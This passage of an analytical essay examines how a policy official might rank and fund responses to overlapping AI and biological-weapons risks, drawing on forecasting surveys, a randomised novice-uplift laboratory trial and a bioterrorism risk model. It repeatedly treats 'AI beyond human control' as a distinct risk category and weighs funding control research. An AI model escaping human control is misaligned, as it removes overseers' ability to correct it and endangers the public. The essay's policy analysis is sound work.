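| Under biological weapons | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Under AI | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Under both | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

Biological weapons rank first in one row and AI ranks first in the next, although the official has the same beliefs about the world in both. If she counts the attacks under both biological weapons and AI, she overstates the total risk by almost half.

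The larger figures can still be correct as estimates of how much the yearly risk would fall if one source of it were removed. It would fall by 2.2 percentage points if AI gave attackers no help and never escaped control, and by 1.5 points if nobody could make a biological weapon. These reductions include some of the same deaths, so adding them together would count those deaths twice. Any disaster that needs two causes creates this problem, because removing either cause would prevent it, and nobody can say how much of the risk comes from each.

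She could give AI-assisted attacks their own entry. That would fix the total, but the ranking would then depend on how finely she divides the list. At 1.2%, AI-assisted attacks would come first, just above AI beyond human control. If she split them into attacks by governments and attacks by individuals, at 0.6% each, AI beyond human control would come first.

AI may also prevent some deaths, for example by helping researchers develop vaccines faster. If the official counts the epidemics AI makes possible, she should also count the ones it stops, but a list of dangers has no obvious place for them.

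### Manheim's case for keeping them apart

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, has argued that the differences between the two dangers matter much more than the similarities. Pathogens have to infect human bodies, which change very little and are studied intensively. AI could also do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy and politics. Governments have a treaty against biological weapons, rules for reporting diseases and standards for laboratory safety. Manheim thought AI had nothing comparable, and that funding to reduce its risks was at most a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

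Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is supposed to use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Because this work concerns both AI and biological weapons, an official who had to record the money under only one of them would have to choose by convention.

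Manheim's argument that AI and biological weapons are very different is a good reason not to copy policies from one to the other. It doesn't rule out overlap between them, since very different dangers can still interact, as when an earthquake breaks a dam and causes a flood. Manheim set the interaction between AI and biological weapons aside as a critical but different topic.

He has also warned against treating the overlap as a single danger. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," he said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* A chatbot that advises a beginner is a different problem from a specialised design tool in a government laboratory. Manheim thinks people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. He answers that most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the skills and resources for a biological attack.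 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that many people may have the motive and lack only the ability, which AI could give them.

The official needs to know how much AI helps attackers use biological weapons, because if it gave them no real help, she could keep separate entries for AI and biological weapons and ignore the overlap.

### A test that AI passed early

In a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters estimated the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how each of 13 AI capability scenarios would change it. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

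Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A consistent forecaster's 0.3% already allows for the possibility that AI would pass the test. Her estimate if AI passed was 1.5%, so a 20% chance of passing would by itself account for the whole 0.3% (20% × 1.5%). She must therefore have thought AI at least 80% likely to fail. Now that AI has passed, she should raise her estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%, five times her original figure.

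There are reasons to raise the estimate by less than 1.2 percentage points. A forecaster who imagines AI passing the test will probably also imagine that it has improved faster than she expected at everything else. Her 1.5% will include the effects of those other abilities, so the 1.2-point difference is not the risk added by this ability alone. She may also have thought that any AI able to pass such a hard test would be very useful in a laboratory. If the test turned out to be easier for AI than she had assumed, passing it is weaker evidence of what AI can do for an attacker.

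How well an AI model answers questions is different from how well it helps a beginner answer them. When SecureBio gave parts of the test to about three dozen leading experts, they scored 22% on average, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using AI scored 28%, about half of the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found that novices using AI outperformed both experts and novices with only the internet on a range of computer-based biology tasks.

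AI companies have responded to results like these. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than that the models do help. Until then, companies could cite tests on which AI did worse than experts as reassurance. Once AI did better, they no longer could, but the tests still couldn't measure how much difference AI would make to someone actually working in a laboratory.

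### What 153 novices managed in eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured that difference between June and August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters switched off. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI. The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone on laboratory tasks, with the equipment they needed but hardly any instructions.

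Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

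The trial rules out a very large effect. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them, and the median forecasts were success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. If the true rate with AI were 27%, a trial of this size would produce four or fewer successes only about once in a million times.

Some results suggested that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they devised after the main one, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

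### Old models and new ones

The trial tested the models of mid-2025, which companies have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as an estimate of the worst case. Their nonprofit describes the result as a "snapshot" and wants to repeat the trial regularly, in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that newer models might do better. It used the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models to examine a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. According to the original coding, 56 of the 77 people with AI had got this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had chosen an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%)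 went on to complete the task.

Rodriguez and colleagues show that bad advice contributed to the low success rates, which many people had taken as proof that laboratory work depends on practical skills no chatbot can teach. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, but they did not run a new trial. The participants who got the planning wrong might have failed in the laboratory anyway, and those who got it right may have been more able, so the 41% may be too high an estimate for the rest.

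Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Finding people who can run one is a bigger obstacle than money, since setting up the first trial took a team of four more than a year. In a list of lessons published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran that trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and proposes a new one about every six months. The trial also covered only novices. AI might add more to the danger by helping people who already have some of the skills, but researchers would find it harder to recruit teams of trained scientists and to define success for them.

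### How much the trial moved the forecasts

Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters again three months after the first survey, and 65 responded. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 had been 0.3%, using a broader definition of such an outbreak than the 2025 study did. After learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

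That is a small change for such a surprising result, and part of it may be because the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then. It is also tiny compared with their original disagreement, since a quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

The forecasters apparently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. When they imagined that 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it would succeed in a repeat of the trial, their median estimate for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in the success rate therefore roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. They didn't expect such a large improvement soon, though. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

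The trial also makes it harder to decide which forecasters to trust. Virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 40% with AI and 30% without, while superforecasters said 16% and 8%. In the 2022 tournament, however, specialists had predicted AI's test scores more accurately. Specialists may be better at predicting what AI can do, and generalists at predicting what people will manage to do with it, but the evidence for this is one trial and a few benchmarks. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

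### Turning a laboratory result into a yearly risk

If a future trial did find a large effect, the official would still need to know how much more likely an epidemic had become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models this for attacks by individuals or very small groups. It leaves out governments, which have caused most past deaths from biological weapons.

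The model sorts people into three groups by education. For each group $i$ it needs the number of people $A_i$, the share $L_i$ who could do the laboratory work, the share $O_i$ whom somebody would catch or stop, and the share $R_i$ who would try in a given year. Multiplying by $E$, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, gives the expected number of epidemics per year:

$$E \sum_i A_i\,L_i\,(1-O_i)\,R_i$$

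For numbers this small, that is nearly the same as the yearly probability of an epidemic. The sixth quantity is the number of deaths if an epidemic starts, for which Righetti's central figure is 2.5 million.

He estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further help from AI. He then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and gives satisfactory help with planning an attack. The number of people who could carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises only sevenfold, to 1.0%, because most of the added people belong to groups whose members he thinks are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

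Righetti is 90% sure that the risk is between 0.02% and 1.4% without AI's help, and between 0.15% and 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

The 1.0% is a conditional forecast, and nobody has shown that the condition holds. It assumes an increase of ten percentage points in the share of people who succeed, but Hong and colleagues tested simpler tasks and found no increase. An official who treated the figure as an estimate of the present danger would be adding a risk that did not appear in the best available experiment.

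The weakest input to an estimate of the risk from AI-assisted biological attacks is probably the share of people who would try one. Analysts who study cyberattacks have decades of incidents to learn from, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is "effectively zero", so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. People have used biological weapons for a century, but on this point an official ranking these risks knows hardly more about an AI-assisted attack than about an unbuilt technology. Asking more experts may not help much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, says that groups of experts disagree so much on such questions that their answers are an uncertain baseline. Some participants wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for the experts,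 and others worried that nobody had validated this.

The model is mainly useful for showing where AI enters the calculation. AI changes how many people could do the work and perhaps how many would try. Hospitals, vaccines and disease monitoring change how far an outbreak spreads and how many people it kills. The model multiplies these quantities, so halving any one of them halves the result. The official can therefore reduce the risk of an AI-assisted attack by spending on AI safeguards or on public health, without deciding whether the attack counts as an AI risk or a biological weapons risk.

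### Ranking projects instead of dangers

Two safeguards cut the Forecasting Research Institute's risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%: protections on AI models, which apply to AI companies, and screening of orders for genetic material, which applies to the suppliers. Because both reduce the same risk, a ranking of dangers can't be used to decide how to divide money between the two safeguards.

The official can instead rank the projects by how much risk each removes per dollar, which is what Baum and Barrett's formula measures. Here is a small example, again with invented figures. The outcome is more than 100,000 deaths in a year. The risk is 0.3% from biological attacks without AI, 0.6% from attacks that need AI, and 0.5% from AI beyond human control. She is considering four projects:

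- Screening orders for genetic material costs $20 million and cuts both kinds of attack by 40%.
- Safeguards on AI models cost $30 million and cut AI-assisted attacks by 60%.
- Faster detection and treatment of outbreaks costs $50 million and cuts both kinds of attack by 30%.
- Research on keeping AI under control costs $25 million and cuts the third risk by 20%.

The table shows how many percentage points of yearly risk each project removes.

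| Project | Removed if funded alone | Per $10 million | Per $10 million, once she has funded screening and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0.36 | 0.18 | already funded |
| Safeguards | 0.36 | 0.12 | already funded |
| Outbreak response | 0.27 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| AI control research | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Screening comes first. It prevents some AI-assisted attacks that the safeguards would also have stopped, so the safeguards then remove 0.22 points instead of 0.36, but they are still the next best choice. AI control research now ranks above outbreak response, which looked better when the official considered each project alone. Screening and safeguards have already prevented most of the attacks that outbreak response would have helped with. Control research keeps its full value because it addresses a danger that none of the other projects address.

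With $100 million she could fund the three projects that looked best at first, which would remove about 0.673 points. If she replaced outbreak response with control research, she would remove 0.676 points and have $25 million left over. Adding up the first column would count the same prevented deaths more than once. The list of dangers had the same double counting, but here she can correct it by recalculating after each choice.

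She also needs less information than a full ranking would require. Screening and safeguards come first as long as the risk from AI beyond human control is below about 0.9% a year, nearly twice her estimate. Below that limit, her estimate affects only the choice of the third project, which is control research if the risk is above about 0.24% a year and outbreak response if it is below. But experts disagree about AI by far more than a factor of two, so many of their estimates would fall outside the range from 0.24% to 0.9% and lead to a different order.

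The ranking also depends on the threshold. If the official cared mainly about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, she would have to re-estimate every figure, and the risk from biological attacks would probably shrink a lot. If the risk from AI beyond human control shrank much less, control research could move from third place to first.
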